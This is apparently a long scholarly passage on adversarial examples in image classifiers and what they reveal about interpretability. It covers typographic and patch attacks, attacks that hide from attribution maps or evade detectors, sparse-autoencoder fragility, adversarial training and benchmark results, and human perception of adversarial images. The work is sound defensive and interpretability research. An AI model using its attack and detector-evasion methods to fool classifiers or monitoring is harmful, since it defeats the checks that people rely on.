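*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, an article in *Distill*, visualises common combinations of units instead of single ones. An atlas groups similar activations from many photographs and draws one synthetic picture for each group. One of the pictures associated with "great white shark" contained a pattern resembling a baseball. The article predicted that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale could change the label to "great white shark", and doing so did change it.

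The image encoder CLIP makes a different kind of mistake, confusing objects with their written names. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found units in CLIP that respond to both an object and writing associated with it. One responded to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When the researchers put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP labelled it "piggy bank". When they stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. They called these typographic attacks. CLIP made these mistakes because its units respond to writing as well as to photographs and drawings, so responding to a thing in all three forms may not mean that a unit represents the thing itself.

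Most adversarial changes look like noise, so people can't tell which feature they add. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched for changes that people can describe, such as a patch of coloured balls. These feature-level adversaries are different from feature adversaries, which use a hidden change to make the classifier's internal state match a chosen one.

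Their method alters the activations inside an image generator, which then draws a patch covering a sixteenth of the picture. The search minimises

average over x, t and l of [L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R]

C is the classifier, a ResNet50, and L is its error, measured as if the target label were correct. A is photograph x with the patch pasted in at position l after a transformation t, and δ is the change to the generator's activations. R penalises jagged patterns and, in some versions, rewards patches that look like a realistic object other than the target. Because of the average, a patch has to work on many photographs and in many positions.

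As a comparison, Casper and colleagues pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class itself. The classifier gave the target label an average probability of only 0.24%, so a good patch must do more than add a small picture of the target. They then made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The target label's probability averaged 31% but varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

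To test whether the visible features caused the mistakes, researchers tried to reproduce them with ordinary pictures. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies often contained coloured circles, which suggested that adding colourful balls to a picture of a bee would have the same effect. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original as a bee with 55% confidence, and it classified the new picture as a fly with 97% confidence.

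This is good evidence that a person understood something about the network, but we can't tell from it how common such mistakes are. For most of these attacks, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures as patches, and they showed results for the six of 50 photographs where the target's probability rose most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. The patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies, so the network doesn't simply treat coloured balls as a sign of flies. An explanation has to mention what else is in the picture.

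A feature explanation can also predict an attack's side effects. In a classifier's last layer, each label has a direction w_c, and its logit is the product of that direction with the internal state. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, reasoned that an attack from "truck" to "car" should affect every other label in proportion to

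w_c · (w_car − w_truck)

In one such attack, the score for "ship" rose and the score for "horse" fell, as predicted. For vision transformers trained on ten classes, the correlation between the predicted effects on the other eight labels and the effects estimated from gradients was 0.89 when the last hidden layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. The higher correlation is partly due to the layer's small size, because ten logits computed from two numbers can't all vary independently.

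### Attribution maps and visualisations that mislead

A saliency map can change completely while the label and the logit stay the same. Suppose the "dog" logit is max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). For the pixels (0.51, 0.50), the logit is 0.51 and the map is (1, 0). Changing each pixel by 0.01 to get (0.50, 0.51) leaves the logit at 0.51 but changes the map to (0, 1), moving all the attribution from the first pixel to the second.

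Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2017 that this also happens in real image classifiers. They searched for tiny image changes that altered an attribution map as much as possible while preserving the label, and could move the highlighted area away from the object. Such maps can still describe the gradient accurately, but they aren't a stable list of the evidence for the label. In the two-pixel example, both maps correctly show which pixel would change the logit if it changed slightly.

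An attacker can also change the classifier's label and hide what caused the change. Attribution maps usually highlight an adversarial patch, which reveals the attack. But some patches fool the classifier and also stop Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, from highlighting them.

Feature visualisations can mislead because they look so unlike photographs. In 2023 Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues gave a network extra units that could distinguish the two. A unit could then behave normally on photographs but respond during visualisation to an unrelated pattern the researchers had chosen. The resulting picture showed that pattern instead of what the unit responded to in photographs.

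Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this arrangement. Still, a visualisation is evidence of how a unit responds to photographs only if the unit responds to synthetic pictures in much the same way. Feather and colleagues' work on model metamers gives some reason to doubt that it does, because networks gave normal labels to synthetic inputs that people couldn't recognise.

Researchers can also choose the concept first and then look for its direction. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates the classifier's internal states for pictures that contain something, such as a snout, from its states for pictures that don't. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out that this direction can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of pictures without the concept, and show how an attacker can exploit this.

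A simple way to find a "snout" direction is to subtract the average state for other pictures from the average state for snout pictures. If snout pictures average (2, 2) and street scenes average (0, 2), the direction is (2, 0). If we compare the same snout pictures with bird pictures that average (2, 0), the direction is (0, 2), which is at right angles to the first.

### How stable are sparse-autoencoder features?

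A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, but it can break down the same internal states in many ways. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds, starting weights and order of the data. Each learned a different set of directions. But suppressing classes with any of these sets lowered the classifier's accuracy along nearly identical curves, and the same classes were hardest to suppress.

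*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much of an autoencoder's apparent success comes from training. In one test on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the directions the autoencoder uses to rebuild the model's state were kept at their random starting values. This partly random autoencoder explained 43% of the variation in the states, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. But its best single features identified known concepts almost as well, scoring 0.67 against 0.72. Training made more difference when features were edited to change the model's behaviour, where the partly random autoencoder scored 0.56 and the trained one 0.72.

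The same paper compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained features at two of the four layers had clearer themes than the random ones, while many features at the other two layers were ambiguous.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested features against concepts that people had marked in images. They used autoencoders trained on CLIP and on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. They changed chosen attributes of the images and checked whether the matching features changed too. A longer list of autoencoder directions could make this match worse, so it may look more detailed but be less useful for explaining what changed in an image.

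The most detailed tests of small input changes use text. Li and colleagues changed a single token in a prompt and measured how many of the prompt's most active features remained. Changes chosen to disrupt these features left about 20% to 30% of them. Other changes, chosen to imitate an unrelated prompt, nearly doubled the overlap between the two prompts' features.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the language model's own states had changed as much. They trained simple classifiers on those states to detect one broad property of each prompt, such as whether it was harmful. After the attacks, the share of prompts where these classifiers missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. They conclude that the autoencoder's features are fragile even when the model's understanding is not. That is plausible, but the check is coarse, because a state could keep one yes-or-no property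 while changing in many other ways. Changing one token can also change what a sentence means.

Milder changes gave more mixed results. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, an average of 66% to 73% of the most active features remained. None of the individual features that Li and colleagues had selected for the test switched on or off, so a particular feature may be dependable even when the full list of active features isn't.

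Part of the instability comes from the cutoff for counting a feature as active. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. It drops the third. If a small change to the input raises the third score by 0.02, the third feature replaces the second, though the underlying state has hardly changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They calculated how often a feature active for a text was also active for a paraphrase of it. For rare features, the average fell from 65% to 50% as the number of features allowed to be active rose from 32 to 128. The rebuilt states became more accurate over the same range, so an autoencoder can score better on the usual measure of quality while its rare features become less reliable.

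Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. A training method aimed at these swaps raised the reliability of rare features by about 9 percentage points. Some of the remaining changes may be correct, because a feature can track a particular word that is missing from the paraphrase.

There is less evidence for images. Stevinson and colleagues made 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images for a CLIP encoder. They then replaced the encoder's state at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. If the attack depended on something the autoencoder's features left out, the reconstruction should have restored the correct label.

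| Layer | Original images, after reconstruction | Attacked images, after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 11% |

Before reconstruction, the encoder got every original image right and every attacked image wrong. The reconstruction preserved most of the attack's effect, which suggests that the attack largely works through directions the autoencoder has already learned from ordinary images. Stevinson and colleagues present this as a preliminary test. It doesn't show whether people would recognise the activated features in the attacked images.

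### One calculation, two uses

Explanations and attacks can even come from the same calculation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2018 as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if her income had been £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program solves the following problem:

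minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x)

Here x describes the applicant, f is the classifier, y′ is the desired decision and d measures the difference between the two descriptions. If x is a photograph, solving the same problem produces an adversarial example. Browne and Swift ask why the result helps us understand a loan decision but makes a decision about an image more puzzling.

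Wachter and colleagues had noticed the similarity and gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. One was that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable measures of distance, which favour small changes to many inputs over changes to only a few. Browne and Swift agree that shorter explanations are usually better, but they cite work by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel was often enough to change the label. A one-pixel change doesn't explain anything, even though no change could be shorter.

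Wachter and colleagues also argue that adversarial images don't describe possible situations, since they lie outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reply that manipulated pictures are part of the real world. Some adversarial images still fool classifiers when printed and photographed.

They attribute the difference to what the numbers mean to people. People already use income, grades and body-mass index to reason about decisions. An applicant can understand an explanation that mentions her age or race, even if she concludes that the decision was unfair. The brightness of one pixel has no comparable meaning, and the things people care about in a picture are spread over many pixels.

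This seems right, but the number stands for income because the bank and its applicants use the form that way, not because of anything the loan classifier does. If the applicant typed £45,000 while earning £30,000, the classifier would still approve the loan. Nobody has given the hidden units of an image classifier a comparable role, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for.

An explanation can also be accurate but impossible for people to understand. Showing someone one of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features might correctly identify what the classifier used, but it wouldn't help them understand the decision.

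Browne and Swift suggest that counterfactual explanations could work for images if we knew what the hidden units meant. In their invented example, neuron 41435 usually activates for hubcaps. Its activation was 0.32 and the classifier labelled the image "building", but if the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car".

That explanation combines two claims. The first is that raising the neuron's activation to 0.87 would change the label, which a researcher can test by setting the activation directly. The second is that a hubcap would raise the activation to 0.87, which requires tests with pictures. If an attacker can reach 0.87 without adding a hubcap, the first claim is still true, but the classifier labels a picture without a hubcap "car". Explaining decisions with named neurons instead of pixels therefore doesn't solve the puzzle, because the names may not describe what activates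 the neurons on adversarial inputs.

### What can the label "dog snout" claim?

If researchers name a unit "dog snout" because it usually responds to snouts, the name can still be useful even if a picture without a snout activates the unit strongly. Browne and Swift hold that whether a unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably its activation correlates with whiskers, and that a concept can have imprecise boundaries. However, the measured reliability depends on which pictures are counted.

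Suppose the unit is active in 90% of photographs with a dog snout and in 1% of those without one. If 10% of the photographs contain a snout, the chance that an active unit indicates a snout is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.91

If only 1% of the photographs contain a snout, the same calculation gives 0.48. In a collection of adversarial pictures with no snouts, it gives 0. The unit's weights are the same in all three cases, so a claim about its reliability should include a description of the photographs used to measure it.

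The rest of the image can also activate the snout unit when the snout itself is absent. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that image encoders may infer a concept from its surroundings even after its pixels are erased. The paper's leading explanations for the label "deer" include "hunting" and "wildlife", concepts that usually accompany deer in pictures.

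If a unit labeled "snout" stays active when a dog's snout is covered, it may be responding to the rest of the dog. That would be a mistake if the label means "a snout is visible here", but it might be correct if the label means "this animal has a snout". Calling the unit a "snout-like pattern detector" wouldn't help, because the visible part of the picture may contain no such pattern.

Tests on photographs can provide evidence that the unit usually responds to snouts in pictures of a certain kind, and changing the unit's activation can show that it affects the label. Neither result establishes that the unit's state is about snouts, and so is false when there is no snout. The adversarial picture doesn't refute that claim either, since a state about snouts could sometimes be wrong. One could also say that the state is about "a snout or whatever the attacker added", which would make it true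 of both pictures. Philosophers call the difficulty of ruling out such either-or interpretations the disjunction problem, and more examples of what activates the unit won't solve it.

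## Do defences change what a classifier responds to?

If an attacker can activate a "snout" unit by adding something to a picture, one remedy is to train the network to stop responding to that addition. Adversarial training attempts this, and it has held up better than any other defence tested by experiment. It makes the network harder to fool and changes which features its internal states respond to. A detector tries to spot altered images without changing the classifier.

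### Training against the worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with an inner and an outer part:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the list of weights, L is the network's error on image x with label y, and E is the average over the training images. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, for instance all changes of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 to each colour value. The inner part finds the change that most increases the current network's error. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error.

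In the earlier classifier, the two measurements average 1 and 0.1 for dogs. With weights of 1 and 10, a typical dog scores 2. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 can subtract 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.2, which lowers the score to −0.2 and makes the classifier give the wrong label. Each unit of weight on the second measurement adds 0.1 to the dog's score but lets the attacker subtract 0.2, so the outer part lowers that weight. With weights of 1 and 0, the dog scores only 1, but the attacker can lower that only to 0.8, so the label stays correct.

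Nobody can calculate the worst change so directly for a deep network, so training uses a search called projected gradient descent. The search starts from a random point within the cap and moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the error. It then pulls back any value that has passed the cap. If a colour value is 100 in the photograph, the cap is 8 and the steps are 2, the search might start at 103 and move to 105, 107 and 109. It would then pull the value back to 108. After about ten steps, the network takes an ordinary training step on the altered image with its original label. This changes the weights, so the search has to start again for the next images.

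A search of this kind could miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the errors there were all similar. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other searches based on gradients wouldn't do much better. They also found that small networks couldn't learn to resist attacks well, since this takes more capacity than classifying ordinary images.

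With a ten-step search, each training step also takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

### How robust are the best classifiers?

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare defended classifiers under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack.

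| Test and classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cap of 8: ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, cap of 8: best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, cap of 4: ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, cap of 4: adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, cap of 4: best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The newest models in these tables date from 2024, so better ones may exist. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the same leaderboard in July 2026 and gives 75.28% for a CIFAR-10 model that the table lists at 73.10%. The reason for the difference isn't clear. By either figure, the best listed classifiers fail on about a quarter of these small pictures after changes that people mostly wouldn't notice.

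Defences have improved, but progress has slowed. In the late-2020 copy of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and the best model scores 65.87%. The best score rose by about eight points over the next four years.

The best robust ImageNet model has higher clean accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50, but it is also a larger and more modern network. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of the models were compared with a related design because he had no exact match. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points, but that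 figure is based on just ten models.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further the same kind of training could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula of this form to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the error that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. When they converted the predicted error into accuracy, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. That is roughly a billion times the number of operations used for their best model, which was a little over 10^21.

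This estimate is very uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data, and it applies to one family of networks and one way of training them. But it does make it unlikely that training larger versions of today's networks will solve the problem alone. Bartoldson and colleagues expect more from better algorithms and designs than from scale.

They also found that a perfect score might not be desirable. In a small study, they showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would agree with the original label for only about 90% of the attacked test set. In one case, the attack had changed a small picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse".

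For vision-language models, researchers usually work on the image encoder or a later stage of training instead of doing adversarial training from scratch. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) replaces LLaVA's original encoder with adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders and tests the result on captioning and visual question answering. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares several robust encoders in LLaVA, including some adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation cap of 4. The paper's own method also uses attacked images during LLaVA's instruction tuning, so that the language model adapts to them too. This worked better than a robust encoder alone.

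Commercial models remain vulnerable too. The attacks by Zhao and colleagues still often succeeded on GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, so the weakness has persisted despite much greater general ability.

### Why published defences lost their scores

How far a robust accuracy can be trusted depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. The late-2020 leaderboard includes four published defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. One of them was meant to work by restricting the network's internal states. Most corrections are smaller. Croce and colleagues give the example of a paper that reported a robust accuracy of 58%, which AutoAttack reduced to 53.42%. *RobustBench* notes that AutoAttack gave stronger evaluations than the original publications in almost every case.

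Many of these defences made the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples without removing them. Suppose a network rounds every colour value to the nearest ten before it classifies the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows it makes no progress. But changes large enough to alter the rounded values still make the network misclassify the image, and an attacker can find them in other ways. For this reason, Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that have zero gradients, act at random, or run their own search on each image.

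Other defences scored lower against later attacks because their designers had tested them only against existing ones. An attacker who knows the defence can design an adaptive attack, which targets the defence along with the classifier. So a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that the next attack may lower, unless it comes with a mathematical guarantee.

Whether a defence merely hides a network's gradients matters for understanding what the network represents, as well as for security. If it does, the network may still use the same faint patterns as before, so its apparent robustness is no evidence that its states now represent anything else.

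### What robust networks respond to

Adversarial training, by contrast, seems to change the states themselves. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Like Sabour and colleagues, they searched for a change to a source image that would bring its state in the last hidden layer close to that of a target image, but they didn't limit the size of the change.

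With the ordinary network, the final picture looked much like the source, although it put the network in nearly the same state as the target did. The robust network produced a picture that looked like the target, including when the search started from random noise and when the target belonged to a class missing from the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from the source image. The search could still bring the ordinary network's internal state close to the target's, but for the robust network it needed changes much larger than any used in training. A feature adversary like the car with a dog's internal state is therefore much harder to make for a robust network. Training on small changes also affected how the network responds to images far from any training photograph, although the training objective doesn't by itself require this.

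However, the search returns only one of the images that produce a given state, and others may look different. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised late-stage metamers of robust networks less well than natural images. Engstrom and colleagues are therefore right to call the states only "approximately invertible".

People could also learn more from the robust network's gradients. Changing an image along the gradient that raised a single unit's activation produced recognisable features without the penalty that feature visualisation usually needs. Different starting images led to the same kind of feature, which also appeared in the test photographs that most activated the unit. These results are much better evidence of what the unit responds to than a picture that depends on a penalty.

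Engstrom and colleagues attribute these results to the choice of S. If S contains only changes that people ignore, training makes the network ignore them too, which pushes it towards features that people use. This explanation fits the earlier finding that adversarial training discards faint features. Discarding those features may also be why adversarial training reduces superposition.

If robust networks all come to rely on the features that people use, they should also become more alike. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adversarially robust networks trained on the same task develop very similar internal states, whatever their design. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), using several designs, three image datasets and four similarity measures, all unaffected by rotating or rescaling the whole set of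 states.

On ImageNet, the states of different networks became more similar as robustness increased, but on CIFAR-10 and a hundred-class version of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a reliable trend. Robust networks agreed on the labels of ordinary images less often than ordinary networks did, and differences in accuracy were too small to explain this.

Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the last step, which turns states into labels. They removed the final layers of robust ImageNet networks and trained new ones on the existing states. The new versions were less accurate but agreed with one another more. Evidently, two networks can have similar states and still draw the boundaries between labels differently.

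They also used the same kind of matching search to make pictures for one network, then showed them to another. Here similarity did increase with robustness on all three sets of images, which suggests that robust networks rely on more of the same features. That weakens the earlier objection to the feature view, which was that networks mostly can't recognise one another's late metamers.

One of their examples shows what such a state might respond to. The target was a fish against a dark background. For two robust networks of different designs, the search added fins and fish-like texture to the source image, but not the dark background. This is the picture we would expect if the state represents only features. Adversarial training has made the networks respond to fins and texture instead of patterns that people can't see, but a picture can have fins and texture without showing a fish.

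### What a detector can read from internal states

A detector examines an image, or the internal states it produces, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Let h_k(x) be the state at layer k of a plain layered network, and let g be any detector that reads this state. If two images share the state, then

h_k(x) = h_k(x′), so g(h_k(x)) = g(h_k(x′))

because a function can't give two results for one input. All later states are then the same too, so a detector that reads layer k and all later layers, in any combination, must reach the same verdict on both images. A larger detector or more training data can't change this.

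Feature adversaries match only approximately, so the strict result doesn't apply to them. A weaker one does. The Lipschitz constant K of a detector is the smallest number for which

|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ K‖a − b‖

holds for every pair of states a and b. It measures how steeply the detector's output can change. Suppose a detector raises the alarm at a score of 0.5, gives an ordinary photograph of a dog 0.2, and has a Lipschitz constant of 3. If an altered car's state is 0.05 away from the dog's, its score is at most 0.2 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.35, and there is no alarm. If the distance is 0.5, the bound is 1.7, which rules nothing out.

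A steeper detector could separate the two states, as long as they aren't equal. But it could also react to equally small differences between ordinary photographs, causing false alarms. The attacker could exploit the steepness too, since a slight further change to the state might switch the alarm off.

A detector that also uses earlier layers is more promising. The altered car's early states still resemble those of the original car, while its late state resembles a dog's. Either state may look normal on its own, so the detector has to check whether they match. But both layers depend on the same pixels. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its alarm score to the quantity that the search minimises, and look for pixels that produce the wrong label without raising the alarm. This extra requirement makes the search harder, but the argument from shared states doesn't establish whether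 it will fail.

### A limit on any detector

Detecting adversarial examples is still difficult when the detector is given the original pixels. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a good enough detector can be turned into a robust classifier. The detector in his proof either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of x.

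Suppose we have a detector that is robust at a cap of 8, and an attacker has changed a dog photograph x by at most 4. We can recover the label as follows:

1. We run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, we use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, we search all images within 4 of the altered one for an image that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is one and lies within 4 of the altered image. Any image it finds is within 4 + 4 = 8 of the original. Within that distance, the detector either rejects an image or labels it correctly, so an accepted image must have the label "dog". A detector robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier robust at ε/2. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though this detector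 rejects some unaltered images.

The proof only works for distances that obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The distances used to cap pixel changes obey it, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not. The proof also assumes unlimited computation when the classifier is in use, because step 2 must search a vast number of images. So it doesn't provide a practical classifier or show that detection is impossible.

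Its main use is to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with a total length of up to 2.9. This implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Exaggerated claims are a likelier explanation for such a gap than unlimited computation, which might account for it in principle. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and nobody then knew how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust.

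Mathematical guarantees rule out this kind of exaggeration, and the results for defences that have them closely match the theorem. One such classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a cap of 4, and a detector with the same kind of guarantee reached 37% at a cap of 8. Being able to reject an image roughly doubles the size of the attack a defence can withstand. This gain is useful but much smaller than the detector papers had claimed.

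### What a pixel cap leaves open

If a classifier is robust to changes up to a certain size, it gives the right label to every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than that amount. This narrows down what its states could represent. If a small change reverses a faint pattern but barely affects a state, that state probably doesn't represent the pattern. Defenders of the feature view then no longer need to appeal to invisible traces of a dog, at least for changes of that size.

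But a classifier can withstand every change within the cap and still respond to fur rather than to dogs. Suppose its answer depends only on a furriness score, which is 1 for every photograph of a dog in the test set and −1 for every other photograph in the set. If the worst change within the cap moves the score by 0.1, the classifier has perfect robust accuracy. It still labels a photograph of a plush slipper "dog" because the slipper is furry. Robust accuracy doesn't reflect this error, because the slipper photograph isn't in the test set and differs from every dog photograph by far more than the cap allows.

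People also ignore many changes that are too large for any small cap on perturbation size, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier got 74.4% right, and the adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across a wider range of corruptions. But a classifier that responded to the animal itself shouldn't misclassify it so often in fog.

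The cap on how much an attack may change an image can also be too wide. To get a perfect score on the attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, a classifier would have to answer "horse" for a picture that people no longer see as a horse. That picture would be an invariance-based adversarial example, and the training objective would reward the classifier for answering "horse". Mądry and colleagues used a cap on the change to each pixel to approximate what looks the same to people, and they left better measures to later work. A better measure would have to match human judgement on each image, including those that people get wrong.

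## Are people misled by the same inputs?

An adversarial example counts as a classifier's mistake because people label the picture differently. But a small change that moves a classifier towards "cat" might also make people slightly more likely to answer "cat". If so, the feature it adds isn't specific to machines. It also matters whether different inputs can produce the same internal state in people, because the argument from shared states relies on this happening in classifiers.

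### Lights and textures that people can't tell apart

Physically different stimuli often look identical to people, and such stimuli are called perceptual metamers. Newton noted that a mixture of wavelengths can look the same colour as a single wavelength, as Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*.

The eye measures colour with three types of cone cell, so it reduces a whole spectrum to three numbers. Suppose medium-wavelength cones respond to one unit of green, yellow and red light with strengths 2, 2 and 0, and long-wavelength cones with strengths 1, 3 and 2. Short-wavelength cones don't respond to any of them. One unit of yellow light then gives short, medium and long responses of (0, 2, 3). One unit of green plus one of red gives the same responses, so the two lights look the same. Computer screens use this effect to show yellow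 without emitting pure yellow light.

No later stage of vision can distinguish two lights that produce the same cone responses, just as no later layer of a classifier can distinguish two images with the same state. Feedback within the brain doesn't change this, because it carries no more information about the light.

Vision also discards detail away from the centre of gaze. Freeman and Simoncelli studied this in 2011 with synthetic versions of photographs. Their method measures texture statistics, such as how strongly responses to edges at different angles and positions vary together, in overlapping windows that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. A program then adjusts random noise until its statistics match the photograph's, as *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* describes.

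People looking steadily at the centre couldn't tell such images apart when each window's size was about half its distance from where they were looking. According to *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance*, this matches the size of the regions that cells in V2, an early visual area, respond to. The exact proportion is less certain. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) re-examined it and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*. Broderick and colleagues found that people can more easily tell a synthetic image from the original photograph than from another synthetic image.

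It is therefore normal for different stimuli, called metamers, to produce the same perceptual state. But human metamers usually differ in the make-up of a light or the arrangement of a texture in peripheral vision, not in whether a picture shows a dog or a car. People can also tell peripheral metamers apart by looking straight at them. Researchers can't search a whole brain for stranger metamers, so they have made adversarial examples for networks and tested them on people.

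### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are misled by the same images as classifiers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that limited further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The altered pictures fooled ten networks at once, each with an added stage that blurred the image as the retina does. No colour value changed by more than 32 of 255 steps. People could see a change of this size, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the animal.

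Elsayed and colleagues also turned the pattern upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern kept its overall size and texture but hardly affected two networks held out for testing. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase in errors at roughly 4 to 9 percentage points.

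Part of that increase may have occurred because the upright pattern obscured parts of the animal that people needed to see. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, error rates were still 13.5% with the upright pattern and 8.9% with the inverted one.

Elsayed and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. For example, they showed people an image of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". Obscuring parts of an aeroplane gives no obvious reason to prefer "dog", yet people chose the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs of animals or vegetables tested. The effect was statistically significant for each pair, but when they grouped the responses by speed, it was not significant among the slower ones.

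### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) mostly used images that other researchers had made to fool classifiers. Many were abstract patterns rather than altered photographs, and a network had confidently given them labels such as "bagel". In most of the experiments, people had to guess the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who beat chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine.

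| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| People's own label from 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Matching a label to one of eight noise-like images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Machine's label for an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

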